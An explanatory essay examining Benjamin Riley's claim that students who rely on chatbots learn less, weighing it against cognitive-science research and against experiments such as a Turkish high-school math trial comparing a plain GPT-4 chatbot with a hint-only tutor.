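# Benjamin Riley on cognitive offloading and why AI may undermine student learning

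## Riley's claim and the learning science behind it

Benjamin Riley is an American education advocate who writes and runs workshops about how people learn and how generative AI works. He argues that students learn by thinking hard about what they are studying, that chatbots such as ChatGPT do this thinking for them, and that students who rely on chatbots therefore learn less. He draws mainly on cognitive science, the study of how people perceive, remember and reason. Much of the research he uses is decades older than the chatbots.

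Riley's shortest statement of the claim comes from an August 2024 interview with the trade newspaper Education Week, Langreo's *Don't Buy the AI Hype, Learning Expert Warns* (2024). Leaning on ChatGPT to do your work, he said, means "less effortful thinking, which means you're learning less." He was commenting on a Wharton experiment with high-school math students, whose result he called predictable. Effortful thinking means sustained, deliberate mental work on a problem or an idea. Riley is making two claims, that students who lean on chatbots think less hard and that people who think less hard learn less. The second claim doesn't depend on chatbots, and psychologists have been testing versions of it for a long time.

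Riley came to education through law and policy, first as a deputy attorney general in California and then as policy director of the NewSchools Venture Fund, which finances new models of schooling. In 2015 he founded Deans for Impact, a nonprofit that brings cognitive science into teacher training, and in April 2024 he launched Cognitive Resonance, which explains human thinking and generative AI to educators. He has never been a classroom teacher, as he told the podcast My EdTech Life in *Navigating AI and Human Cognition with Benjamin Riley*.

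Riley's doubts about classroom technology predate AI. Personalized learning, as he defines it, uses technology to give students more control over what they study and how fast. By his own account in Educational Leadership's *Personalization vs. How People Learn* (2017), he promoted it for years before turning against it in a 2014 blog post. He then debated Alex Hernandez, a partner at a fund for charter schools, in *Should Personalization Be the Future of Learning?* Riley argued that the approach would not work for many students, particularly poor ones, and Hernandez replied that critics overrate the average traditional classroom. A decade later, in *Benjamin Riley*, an interview with the education news site The 74, he pointed to the collapse of AltSchool, a well-funded personalized-learning venture, and said of AI tutoring that "for the same reasons it failed before, it will fail again."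 That record is a reason to hear him out, but only weak evidence that he is right about AI, since a school company can fail for reasons unrelated to how memory works.

### Why stored knowledge makes thinking easier

Riley relies on Daniel Willingham, a cognitive psychologist at the University of Virginia, more than on any other scientist. In *Why Don't Students Like School?*, Willingham (2009) presents what he calls just about the simplest model of the mind possible. It consists of the outside world, working memory, and long-term memory. Working memory is small and holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. Long-term memory is a lasting store of facts and procedures, which stay out of awareness until needed. In this model, thinking means combining information in new ways, and it happens in working memory. Learning means getting something from working memory into long-term memory.

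Working memory is small. Riley gives the example of a mental grocery list, where most people struggle to remember more than six or eight items. Long-term memory has no comparable limit, and that difference is why stored knowledge matters so much for new thinking.

A pupil has to solve 8x − 9 = 47. She knows to undo the subtraction and then the multiplication, so she adds 9 to both sides and gets 8x = 56. If she has memorized 8 × 7 = 56, she sees at once that x is 7, and she has attention to spare for noticing something more useful than the answer, which is that each step reversed an operation, starting with the last one.

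Her classmate knows the same procedure but not the multiplication fact. At 8x = 56 he has to count up in eights: 8, 16, 24, 32, 40, 48, 56. While he counts, he must remember the running total, the number of eights so far, the target of 56 and why he is counting. If he loses track, he may write x = 6 and not notice. Even if he gets the right answer, he has spent most of the exercise thinking about multiples of eight rather than equations.

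Willingham says that to think successfully, a person needs the problem in view, the relevant facts and procedures in long-term memory, and enough room in working memory to combine them. The boy has the equation in front of him and knows the procedure, but because he is missing a fact, he doesn't have enough room left in working memory.

Looking up 8 × 7 or using a calculator works well enough for one multiplication. But Hendrick, in *The Most Important Memory is Still the One Inside Your Head*, points out that a pupil who never learned the fact has nothing to compare the screen with, so he would miss a wrong answer that a pupil who knew it would notice. Willingham goes further, arguing that reasoning depends on knowledge of the subject, so someone who can think critically about the start of the Second World War can't necessarily think critically about a chess game. He notes that strong chess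 players owe much of their advantage to remembered positions, which narrow down the moves worth considering. In *The Memory Paradox*, Oakley, Johnston and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish between remembering that an AI can explain photosynthesis and remembering how plants turn sunlight into energy.

Riley used this part of the science long before he wrote about chatbots. His 2017 case against personalized learning uses the multiplication tables as its main example, and he took its central principle almost word for word from Deans for Impact's *The Science of Learning* (2015), a six-page summary of research for teachers. In 2024 he used the same idea to argue that students who fail to build up knowledge find thinking harder each year, which makes school more miserable for them. He expects these students to be the most tempted by a tool that spares them the work.

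Willingham acknowledges that the working memory model is a simplification. He told the British magazine Tes that it accounts for a lot of data but "is probably wrong." Riley's argument relies only on the claims that people can handle few new things at once and that familiar things take less mental effort. Both claims would hold even if much of the theory were revised.

### Why people avoid thinking, and what they remember

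Willingham's best-known thesis is that the mind is not designed for thinking. He defines thinking as solving problems, reasoning, reading something complex, or doing any mental work that takes some effort. He argues that thinking is slow, tiring and unreliable compared with seeing or moving, so people rely on memory whenever they can. He demonstrates this with a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker, in which you have a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and must get the lit candle five feet off the ground. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it. Few people work this out within twenty minutes, but anyone who has met the puzzle before answers immediately from memory.

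Riley told The 74 that effortful thinking is taxing in the way a workout is, and that students, like everybody else, will try to get out of it. In the 2017 article, he had likened the brain to a muscle and teachers to trainers who keep people exercising.

Willingham also holds that people are naturally curious and enjoy mental work when it succeeds. They give up on problems that look too hard and get bored with problems that are too easy. His thesis therefore implies that students will take a shortcut when the work seems unlikely to be rewarding, not that they will take every shortcut. In the debate with Hernandez, Riley reported Willingham's warning that people do not always avoid thinking about challenging subjects.

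A reluctance to think explains why a student might hand work to a chatbot, but not why the student would learn less by doing so. That part of the argument depends on another of Willingham's theses, "memory is the residue of thought," which he restated in American Educator's *Ask the Cognitive Scientist* (2021). People remember what they think about, and neither wanting to remember something nor seeing it many times is enough. Most Americans have handled thousands of pennies but cannot pick the real design out of a set of fakes, because they have never had a reason to think about it.

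Willingham's examples come mostly from lessons that went wrong. A teacher had fourth-graders bake biscuits for a unit on the Underground Railroad because people escaping slavery relied on them for food. Willingham guessed that the pupils spent about 40 seconds thinking about the Underground Railroad and 40 minutes thinking about flour and shortening. In a high-school class on the Spanish Civil War, students discovered PowerPoint and put their energy into fonts and animations.

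He also describes an experiment in which people read the word "piano" in one of two sentences, about movers lugging a piano upstairs or about a professional playing one. Later, the hint "something heavy" helped people who had read about the movers recall the word, but "something that makes music" did not. Both groups had thought about the word's meaning, but what they could recall depended on which part of its meaning they had thought about.

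This exposes a weakness in the gym comparison. Lifting any heavy object strengthens the arm, but the students who worked hard and enthusiastically on PowerPoint learned about PowerPoint. If memory is the residue of thought, students learn what they think about, and effort helps only insofar as it keeps them thinking about what they are meant to learn.

### Retrieval practice

The best experimental support for a link between effort and lasting memory comes from research on retrieval practice, recalling something without looking it up. The standard reference is *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), which reports two experiments by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, psychologists at Washington University in St. Louis.

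In their first experiment, 120 undergraduates studied two short prose passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. They read one passage for seven minutes, then reread it for another seven. They read the other for seven minutes, then spent seven minutes writing down all they could remember without the text, and received no feedback afterwards. Different groups took a final recall test after five minutes, two days or a week.

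| Final test | Read twice | Read once, recalled once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After 5 minutes | 81% | 75% |
| After 2 days | 54% | 68% |
| After 1 week | 42% | 56% |

Students who reread a passage did better on the immediate test than students who practiced recalling it, but worse on both later tests. The gap was larger in the second experiment. Students who read the passage in four successive sessions recalled 83% of its ideas after five minutes and 40% after a week. Those who read it in one session and recalled it in the next three remembered 71% after five minutes and 61% after a week. The students who had only reread were also more confident that they would remember the passage.

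Both groups spent the same amount of time, so diligence doesn't explain the result. The students who practiced recall did something harder, and they did better after a delay. In American Scientist's *Cognitive Confidence* (2025), Willingham compares the rereaders' mistake to that of someone who trains for a push-up contest by doing push-ups on their knees and is delighted by how many they can do.

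The finding also affects how to measure learning. A score that students get with help at hand, or minutes after reading the answer, can make a less effective way of studying look better. For a study of chatbots, the safer measure is unaided performance, meaning how a student does on a test without AI, preferably some time after studying.

The participants in these experiments were university students recalling short texts, so the results may not apply to a twelve-year-old learning to solve equations. A review team writing in Tes found that classroom studies generally supported retrieval practice, but judged the classroom evidence for cognitive science as a whole to be fairly small, weak and spread thinly across many ideas.

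### When effort does not help

Not all effort helps people learn. The clearest reason comes from cognitive load theory, which the Australian psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s. Cognitive load is the demand that a task makes on working memory. Some of it comes from the material. An equation with brackets on both sides, for example, has more parts to keep track of than 8x = 56. Some comes from elsewhere, such as a confusing layout or having to search for a method. Both kinds take up limited working memory, so the useless load leaves less room for thinking about the material.

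A beginner who has no procedure for solving 8x − 9 = 47 has to search for the solution. She compares what she has with what she wants, tries a move, checks whether it brought her closer, and tries another. She may reach the answer, but the search takes up most of her working memory, so she may not notice the pattern that would help her with the next equation.

Sweller and Graham Cooper tested this with algebra students in 1985. Some students solved a series of practice problems. Others studied worked examples, which are complete step-by-step solutions, and solved a similar problem after each one. The students with worked examples spent much less time practicing, then solved new problems of the same type faster and with fewer mistakes. Psychologists call this the worked-example effect. The advantage did not extend to problems with a different structure. Still, these students struggled less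 and learned more, so less effort doesn't always mean less learning.

The worked-example effect weakens Riley's claim less than it might seem to, because the students who studied worked examples were still thinking about algebra, arguably more than those who were searching for a method. Deans for Impact published the second edition of its summary for teachers, *The Science of Learning*, in May 2026, after Riley had left. *The Science of Learning* warns that students can copy the steps of a worked example without asking why they work, and advises teachers to prompt them to explain each one. It recommends worked examples for beginners, while students who know more should move on to solving problems on their own.

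Robert Bjork, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, coined the term "desirable difficulties" for the kind of effort that does improve learning. These are conditions that make practice slower or more error-prone but improve later memory. Retrieval practice is one example. In *Unwanted Ease*, Kaminske describes two others, mixing problem types and spacing out study. Students who practice one type of problem at a time do better during practice than students whose problems are mixed, but worse on the test. Students who cram do better on an immediate test than students who space out their study, but worse on a delayed one.

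Elizabeth and Robert Bjork add that a difficulty is desirable only if the learner has the knowledge to overcome it. Kaminske likewise warns that a task can be too challenging to teach anything, and Deans for Impact writes in its 2026 edition, "Simply making work harder doesn't improve learning." For example, asking a pupil to recall yesterday's lesson is a desirable difficulty if she understood it yesterday, but if she didn't, she will recall nothing.

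Willingham gets the logic about right in the American Scientist interview when he says that learning will probably feel hard, but that something feeling hard does not mean you are learning. So whether a student who works less hard also learns less depends on which kind of effort the student has stopped making. Riley's conclusion follows if the student has stopped thinking about the material, but not if the student has stopped counting in eights or struggling with a confusing worksheet, in which case the student may well learn more.

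### What Riley takes from this research

Working memory, long-term memory and the reluctance to think all appear in Riley's own articles and interviews. Retrieval practice enters his work less directly. The 2015 edition of *The Science of Learning* recommends it through low-stakes quizzes and self-tests. Riley led Deans for Impact when that edition came out, but its main authors were Willingham and Paul Bruno, a former science teacher, according to Riley and Anderson's *The Science of Learning* (2018). In EdSurge's *Bursting the Personalization Bubble* (2016), Riley wrote warmly of a group of Boston teachers who had been reading Willingham and *Make It Stick*, a book on learning by Brown, Roediger and McDaniel (2014). Sweller's theory and the Bjorks' desirable difficulties come from the wider literature, and Riley names neither when he bases his argument on effort in his 2024 interviews.

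Besides his argument about effort, Riley made one based on theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person is thinking, in Education Next's *Generative AI in Education* in spring 2024. He says teachers need this ability and chatbots lack it. *Education Hazards of Generative AI* (Riley and Bruno, 2024) aims to explain to educators how language models work and what hazards they create for schools; Willingham commented on a draft. Riley's sentence about effortful thinking comes from his Education Week interview marking that guide's release.

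In 2018, Riley and Charis Anderson, a colleague at Deans for Impact, recommended worked examples for trainee teachers, saying they "reduce their cognitive burdens" and help them see the underlying concepts. Six years later, he told The 74 he was worried about "a device that alleviates the cognitive burden of schooling." These statements can both be true, because a worked example saves students from searching for a method so they can think about the steps, whereas a finished essay saves them from thinking about the essay. A chatbot can supply either, but Riley's one-line version of his claim for Education Week does not distinguish between them.

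## How AI help could stop students from learning

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head, such as a note, a calculator or a chatbot, to reduce the mental work of a task. People have always done this, mostly without harm. Riley calls what generative AI does "cognitive automation", meaning that it does the thinking a task would otherwise require of a person. "It makes it so you don't have to think as much," he said in The 74's *Is AI in schools promising or overhyped* (2024).

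Cognitive surrender is a newer term, from a research paper that Riley quotes in Cognitive Resonance's *An Illustrated Guide to Resisting "AI Is Inevitable" in Education*. It happens when a user "relinquishes cognitive control and adopts the AI's judgment as their own." The researchers contrast this with using a calculator, where a person deliberately hands over one piece of a task.

Offloading is something a person does, automation is something a tool does, and surrender is a way of treating the tool's answer. A single use of a chatbot can involve all three.

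A shopping list is a simple example of cognitive offloading. The shopper will probably remember fewer of the items, but that doesn't matter because the purpose of the trip isn't to learn the list.

Suppose a pupil solving 8x − 9 = 47 gets to 8x = 56 and divides on a calculator. She has offloaded the arithmetic but still worked out what to do to both sides, which was the point of the lesson. In a lesson on multiplication tables, using the calculator would have replaced what she was there to learn.

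Now suppose she is stuck at the start and asks a chatbot why she should add 9 to both sides. The reply spares her some reasoning, so this is offloading and, by Riley's definition, automation. Whether she learns anything depends on what she does next. If she uses the explanation to solve another equation herself, she has treated it as a worked example. Young (2026) notes in *We need guidelines for learning and AI* that students can learn faster from this kind of help than from floundering. She has surrendered if she copies the step without asking whether it is right.

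A chatbot that writes a whole essay does all the work that a substantial paper demands of a student, which Willingham (2026), in *Students should only use AI for things*, says includes combining several sources, building a detailed argument and anticipating what the reader knows. A student who hands in the essay unread misses that thinking, but she may not have surrendered anything, because she has formed no judgment on the subject and hasn't adopted the AI's. Riley's argument therefore requires only automation, and surrender is an additional concern about students who do care whether the answer is right.

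### The argument, premise by premise

Put together from his interviews and essays, Riley's argument runs like this:

1. Learning requires effortful thinking.
2. People avoid effortful thinking when they can.
3. Generative AI does the thinking that teachers set assignments to produce.
4. So students who use it freely learn less.

People who doubt that learning requires effort usually say that students can put the effort they save on one task into a more worthwhile one. Belshaw's *The "U-shaped curve" of cognitive offloading to AI tools* quotes a summary by Philippa Hardman, who says the education researchers Lodge and Loble argued in March 2026 that offloading isn't inherently harmful to learners. Hardman also cites a 2025 warning from Favero and colleagues that offloading undermines learning unless the freed effort goes into other meaningful tasks.

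Riley can accept that some offloading helps without weakening his argument much, as long as "effort" in his premise means thinking about the material. But a lot then depends on whether students put the effort they save into something harder, and he doubts they will.

Some evidence supports his doubt. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, ran a nationally representative survey of 13- to 17-year-olds in 2026, and 70% said they use AI for schoolwork. Of those, 63% said they use it to get answers instead of working them out themselves, which comes to about 44% of all the teenagers. Asked how they use AI, with more than one answer allowed, 35% said they fix or improve its answers with what they already know, 31% said they rewrite them to sound like themselves, and 25% said they take them as they are. Unlike fixing an answer, rewriting it to sound like yourself can be done with little thought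 about the subject. These percentages don't show how often students do any of this, so they are evidence only that the tendency is common.

Students' lack of interest in AI tutors suggests the same thing. Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free online lessons, built a tutoring chatbot called Khanmigo, which is meant to prompt students to work rather than hand them answers. In remarks reproduced in Riley's guide, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, has since said that Khanmigo was "a non-event" for many students and that they didn't use it much. Students took up ChatGPT without needing to be persuaded. They may have ignored Khanmigo because it wasn't very good, but the contrast is what you would expect if people prefer tools that spare them work to tools that give them more.

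People often dispute the claim that AI does the thinking an assignment is for by pointing out that calculators did not end mathematics. Willingham's post has a good answer. Teachers could give students a reason to learn arithmetic by reminding them that they would have no calculator in the exam. Teachers can't do the same for writing, because an exam can't reproduce the work of a long paper. Willingham also points out that most people already accept that someone who has mastered arithmetic gains nothing from doing it by hand in an algebra problem, but that someone still learning algebra shouldn't use a calculator's algebra functions. The comparison therefore supports restricting AI at least as well as it supports not worrying about it.

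A more serious complaint is that "offloading" is too loose a word to support any conclusion, since it covers both writing a shopping list and having someone else write your essay. I think that complaint is right about the word, and "cognitive automation" is only slightly better, because it covers both having AI explain a step and having it write the whole essay. The argument still works because it also considers what assignments are for. To apply it, a teacher has to decide, for each assignment, which mental work students are meant to practice and whether the AI is doing that work. A physics teacher may be happy for AI to polish the prose of a lab report, while a colleague may reply that students need to learn to write in physics too. Willingham uses this example and says the choice is a matter of judgment.

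Students who use AI "freely" learn less if they mostly hand over the work they were supposed to practice, but it doesn't follow that any use does harm. Hong (2026), in *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down*, reports an OECD finding that students who use AI once or twice a week perform about as well as those who don't use it, and warns that near-daily use can create a negative feedback loop. This pattern is consistent with heavy use being harmful, but it is weak evidence about causes because students who use AI every day may differ from the others in many ways that also affect their scores.

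### Who will be most tempted

Riley thinks AI will harm some students more than others. When The 74 asked him whether rich children would get human tutors while everyone else got chatbots, he said he worried instead about the students who find school hardest because they know least. He thinks they will be the most tempted to let AI do their work, especially the writing. If they do, they will learn even less, and the next assignment will be harder still. Children of privilege, he said, are the academic success stories, and many of them enjoy thinking and will avoid outsourcing it. He expects the existing divide between these students to become much wider.

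Robin Lake, who directs the Center on Reinventing Public Education (CRPE), a think tank at Arizona State University, worries about a different inequality, in which poorer students get too little of a useful technology. In August 2024 her center reported that suburban school districts were more than twice as likely as urban or rural ones to train their teachers about AI. Irhum Shafkat, the only student at the meeting that led to CRPE's report, had grown up in Bangladesh with few educational opportunities and credited Khan Academy's online lessons with changing his life.

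These worries are compatible, since a student could have free chatbots but no good teacher to guide him in using them. Shafkat's story is about access to lessons, while Riley is worried about students avoiding assignments. But Riley gave no figures in the interview on which students use AI most or are harmed most by it. His confidence about privileged children also seems doubtful, because 70% of American teenagers use AI for schoolwork and they can't all be struggling students.

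Riley himself has described a pressure on strong students to use AI. In an August 2026 essay for Cognitive Resonance, he writes that students often tell him they don't want to be made fools of. If classmates get better grades by using AI, even students who would rather do the work may feel they have to use it too. He calls this "a cognitive race to the bottom." If he is right, children who enjoy thinking are not as safe as he suggested in 2024. The gap could still widen because the same habit may do more harm to students who know less, but this needs to be measured.

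### The separate argument that AI cannot tutor

Riley has another argument against AI in schools, which is easy to confuse with his argument about cognitive offloading. He says language models can't tutor because they can't think.

Riley's main example, from a 2024 essay in Education Next, is an algebra problem. A pen and a crayon cost $2.50 together, and the crayon costs $2 less than the pen. If P is the price of the pen, then P + (P − 2) = 2.50. Adding 2 to both sides gives 2P = 4.50, so the pen costs $2.25 and the crayon 25 cents. When he asked Khanmigo to help him simplify the equation, it repeatedly suggested that he had made a mistake when he hadn't, and eventually prompted him to reconsider whether 2 + 2.5 is 4.5.

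Riley knows algebra, so the mistake didn't harm him, but an eighth-grader learning it for the first time might well have believed the chatbot and given up a correct method. Riley suggested calling this "anti-learning," because the tool was correcting errors that the student hadn't made. He conceded that a critic could call the example cherry-picked and that nobody had good data on how often such errors happened. Khan Academy told The 74 that Khanmigo occasionally makes mistakes and now uses a calculator for numerical problems.

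A calculator fixes the arithmetic but not what Riley thought was the deeper failure, which was that Khanmigo had no understanding of his thinking as he tried to justify his steps. A good teacher who thinks a pupil has gone wrong will try to find the misconception, but Riley thought Khanmigo was only generating text in response to his prompts.

He put this most bluntly in *AI is not doomed to fail in education* (Riley, 2024), an open letter to Lake, who had written an essay replying to his interview with The 74. The letter begins by rejecting the interview's headline. Riley wrote that he had never said AI was doomed to fail, because AI is a tool, and a hammer can hit a nail or a head. By his account, Lake wanted people to ask how they would shape the transformation AI was bringing. He replied that he was trying to shape it by stopping her and others from promoting uses that could hurt students.

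He then writes in the letter that language models don't think, reason, generalize or form abstractions the way humans do, and that they have no theory of what is happening in a user's mind. He calls them stochastic parrots, a phrase for systems that use statistics to string words together without understanding them. He concludes that schools should not use them to tutor children now, "and probably not ever."

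Riley went through the evidence Lake had cited for AI's promise, which included a study of a Facebook group in which teachers discussed AI, an article that he thought leaned on companies' own data, and two randomized trials. In the larger trial, with 1,136 participants, AI assistance for computer science teachers led them to take up students' contributions 13% more often. The smaller trial had 29 participants and reported richer mathematical tasks. Riley was unimpressed but didn't dispute that AI could be useful in such ways. He didn't need to, because both trials used AI to improve teaching, and neither result measured what students learned.

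His 2024 account of what models can't do is now badly out of date. AI has since proved major open theorems in mathematics, which is hard to describe as a parrot guessing at words. The qualification "the way humans do" makes his claim partly defensible, but a teacher deciding whether to trust a chatbot with eighth-grade algebra will care more about whether it gets the algebra right. Proving theorems doesn't show that a model can tell what a confused thirteen-year-old has misunderstood, so his point about other minds is still open. Settling it now requires evidence from actual tutoring rather than a list of things models supposedly can't do.

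The offloading argument applies even to capable models. A student who knows that a chatbot makes algebra mistakes has a reason to check its work, and checking requires thinking. If the chatbot is accurate, the student loses that reason. In his August 2026 essay, Riley adds that companies now market AI agents, which carry out whole tasks on their own, directly to students. He considers agents worse than chatbots for cognitive development because a chatbot at least requires some interaction. Progress in AI therefore strengthens his case about homework, even though it undercuts his case against AI tutors.

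Lake has become more cautious about results. In *Getting Beyond the Lightbulb Stage*, Lake and Haderlein (2026) still hold that AI could radically improve how students learn, but they find that many AI products don't meet schools' needs and that AI is not yet transforming education. Lake explains in CRPE's *From Point Solutions to Transformation* that they had expected to find that the right tools were missing, and that they talked to more than 50 people, including developers, funders and parents. In 2024, Riley had said that neither Lake nor anybody else had evidence that AI improved learning. She now agrees with him that AI's promise is unrealized, but not that schools should stop pursuing it.

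### What Riley accepts and what he wants schools to do

Riley does not object to every use of AI in schools. He told Langreo that he has no problem with a teacher asking a chatbot for a 60-minute lesson plan, because the teacher can use her own knowledge to decide how much of it to keep. He also approves of using AI to translate materials for students learning English, since these models are good at language. He mentioned scheduling and grades to The 74.

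Riley and Paul Bruno are warier about lesson plans in their guide. They warn that a model may put topics in an order that doesn't build knowledge, and that it is more likely to make plausible errors on more complex topics. They advise teachers to give the model examples of good material to imitate.

Riley's argument about offloading explains why he can allow teachers to use AI to draft lessons. A teacher needs a usable lesson, and it doesn't much matter who drafted it, whereas a student's essay is useful only for the thinking that went into it. The argument gives less support to trainee teachers using AI this way, because they may be planning lessons partly to learn how.

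Willingham's August 2026 post turns the same distinction into a rule for students. He was dissatisfied with the policies of large school districts. Los Angeles lets students over 13 use AI to brainstorm and to edit their writing as long as they produce the text and cite what the AI contributed. Chicago encourages students to use it as a study partner. Willingham thinks such policies suit the workplace, where the product matters, but that students learn by brainstorming and editing, so AI shouldn't do those things for them. His first version of the rule is "Only use AI for what you already know how to do." He then adds the word "well," because a student who can write a decent paragraph still benefits from writing more.

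Riley gives two replies to the objection that AI could support beginners by offering pointers. First, beginners don't know enough to ask good questions, so they will type a vague prompt and accept whatever polished version comes back. Second, students could ask for criticism or counterarguments and learn from them, but that is harder, and he thinks that, given human nature, it is a lot to expect of most students.

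Riley quotes the rule in his August essay and concludes that AI is "not a learning tool," since students would use it only for things they had already learned. This goes further than Willingham, who says he is discussing students' independent use of general chatbots and that a product custom-made for instruction is a different matter. Willingham also grants that some students would learn from an AI critic some of the time. His doubt is about what most students will choose to do on their own, which is as much a reason for supervision and better design as for avoiding AI.

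Riley's own guide to resisting AI quotes evidence for the exception, from a Stanford review which found that chatbots built to give step-by-step reasoning instead of direct answers show more promise than general-purpose tools. The review also found very little strong causal research, so this evidence is tentative. Young proposes a looser rule, that students shouldn't use AI on a first attempt. He agrees that students can't learn a skill from work they hand over entirely, but under his rule a student who has tried a problem and got stuck could still ask for a hint.

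Riley's recommendations for schools follow from both of his arguments. In the letter to Lake, he asks schools not to use language models as tutors and to resist tools that take over the challenge of writing. He argues that if schools can ban smartphones, they can limit AI too. He also wants them to teach AI literacy, meaning how the models work, how they harm the environment, and why people shouldn't trust what they produce, rather than how to write a good prompt. He rejects the idea that schools must reorganize themselves because students will use AI at work, pointing out that computers changed working life without schools devoting much of their time to teaching computer use.

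By 2026 his tone was more urgent. *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (Riley, 2026) was published with a summary complaining that adults seem unwilling to stop teenagers from automating their thinking. In his guide, Riley argues that policy and social norms have worked against other addictive products marketed to children. In August he wrote that he had some early ideas about what to do, drawn from communities that refuse technology.

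A school ban on AI would be hard to enforce. In *Pause AI in Schools. But Not Before You Do This First*, Renteria, chief program officer at Common Sense Media, compares such bans to abstinence-only sex education, which failed to stop teenagers from having sex. Renteria expects a ban to slow down students looking for an easy answer but not to stop them from finding one. Riley's phone comparison doesn't fully answer this objection, because a school can keep phones out of a classroom, but he says himself that many students use AI after school hours, when no teacher is watching. Schools could move more work into supervised lessons, but that would suit an algebra problem much better than a ten-page paper.

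## What the experiments Riley cites found

The best test of Riley's claim is how students perform without AI, because a score earned with a chatbot reflects the chatbot's work as well as the student's. The Wharton experiment that he called predictable in 2024 measured performance both with and without AI. An ordinary chatbot raised students' scores while they were using it but lowered their scores when they later worked without it.

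### The Turkish math trial

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran that experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey in the fall of 2023. They reported it in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, which the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published in 2025 under a more careful title, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

The trial ran for four 90-minute sessions in each of about fifty classes and covered about 15% of the semester's math. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic and solved examples on the board. Students then worked through practice problems and took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice problems and the exam counted toward students' grades.

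Only the practice period differed between classes. Some classes had just their textbooks and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a plain chat window running on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third set had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers also gave it the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

In one eleventh-grade problem, students had to find the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. If a student asked for the answer, GPT Base would typically give her a solution. GPT Tutor would ask her to show her work. If she had none, its instructions were to start by asking what she knew about the slopes of parallel lines, the idea she needed to practice.

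In the table, the textbook group's scores are plain averages. The other scores add the researchers' estimate of each chatbot's effect to those averages.

| Group | Practice score | Exam score, no help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and looked like a success until the exam, when its users scored 17% lower than the textbook group. The textbook group's average was low, so 17% was a modest loss of 5.4 points out of 100. That is about a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how spread out scores are.

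Students with GPT Base didn't realize they had learned less than the others, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam, though they hadn't. In Roediger and Karpicke's study, the students who reread the material had been similarly overconfident.

GPT Base also gave the right answer only 51% of the time when the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. The researchers found no evidence that it had taught students wrong methods, which would have made them do especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions GPT Base tended to get wrong through faulty reasoning. They also found that the chatbot's arithmetic errors hurt practice scores about as much as its faulty reasoning did, although students who were following the steps should have caught the arithmetic errors.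 They concluded that students were simply copying.

Riley's argument depends on this explanation, and the students' messages fit it, but the exam results leave some doubt. On problems that GPT Base always solved correctly, exam scores fell by an estimated 3.5 points, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no fall at all. Current models rarely fail at high-school math, so the 17% figure may overstate what a student would lose by copying from one today. It could also understate the loss, since a more reliable chatbot gives students even less reason to think.

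Students took the exam right after the practice, so the trial didn't measure what they remembered a week later. It is a limited test of Riley's prediction that AI will widen the gap between strong and weak students. Both chatbots narrowed the spread of practice scores, but neither significantly changed the spread of exam scores, and the researchers found little sign that some kinds of students lost more than others. Four sessions may be too few to produce the spiral Riley describes, in which each missed lesson makes the next one harder.

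### Whether the hint version supports Riley or his critics

Students with GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high as the textbook group in practice, then about the same on the exam. Riley's critics can point out that the same model did harm in one version and no detectable harm in the other. The harm depended on whether the model gave students the solution, so using AI doesn't by itself mean that students learn less.

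But GPT Tutor avoided the harm by not doing students' thinking for them, which is what Riley objects to. Students who used it sent more messages and spent 13% more time with it than students spent with GPT Base, and they increasingly tried problems themselves before asking for help, as his argument would predict. Despite their extra success in practice, they learned no more than students with a textbook.

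The results for the hint version therefore support Riley's explanation of the harm and count against any claim that all AI use is harmful, but they give schools little reason to buy an AI tutor. Conditions in the experiment were also more favorable than those most students will face, because teachers had prepared material for every problem and staff kept students off other websites. A student at home who gets tired of hints can open an ordinary chatbot in another tab.

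A later experiment on chess suggests that this temptation matters. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes a three-month study in which Hamsa Bastani and her co-authors gave AI help to chess club students. Students who got tips only when the system chose to provide them improved their performance by 64%, while those who could also ask for help whenever they liked improved by 30%. This is evidence for Riley's premise that people ask for more help than is good for them, and Bastani says they do so even when they know that it hurts their development. It isn't evidence that AI stops people from learning, since both groups improved.

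Other experiments have found losses like the one in Turkey. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes work by Liu and colleagues in which AI improved people's results in math and reading but left them less persistent and less successful on later tasks without it. Shen and Tamkin also found in 2026 that software developers who learned a new programming library with AI's help did much worse than others when tested without it.

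### What the research on cognitive surrender measured

Riley's guide to resisting AI also relies on the paper about cognitive surrender, the habit of adopting an AI's answer as one's own judgment. In the passage Cognitive Resonance quotes, the researchers report that when AI was available, people "readily engaged it and frequently adopted its answers." They say this is partly because AI's answers sound fluent and confident, which makes people less inclined to check them.

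This finding is about reliance. It supports Riley's premise that people avoid effort, but it doesn't show that surrender reduces learning, because people might still remember an answer they adopted without scrutiny. To find out, researchers would have to take the AI away and test people on what they had been doing with it, as in the Turkey experiment.

Steven Shaw of Wharton, who co-wrote the paper, draws a more hopeful conclusion than Riley. Podcast host Jeff Young (2026) interviewed him in *The AI Optimist Researching ‘Cognitive Surrender’*. Shaw uses AI in his own research and believes that careful adoption could improve learning. His view doesn't refute Riley's reading, since Riley doubts that most students will be careful.

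A separate study shows how relying on a chatbot can harm learners when it is wrong. According to Stevens Institute of Technology, researchers gave learners a chatbot that sometimes made errors, along with tools for checking its answers and an incentive to report mistakes. On average, learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25 to 30% of practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% for those whose chatbot made none. This fits Riley's experience with Khanmigo better than his argument about offloading, because the harm came from bad information and a perfectly accurate chatbot would have prevented it.

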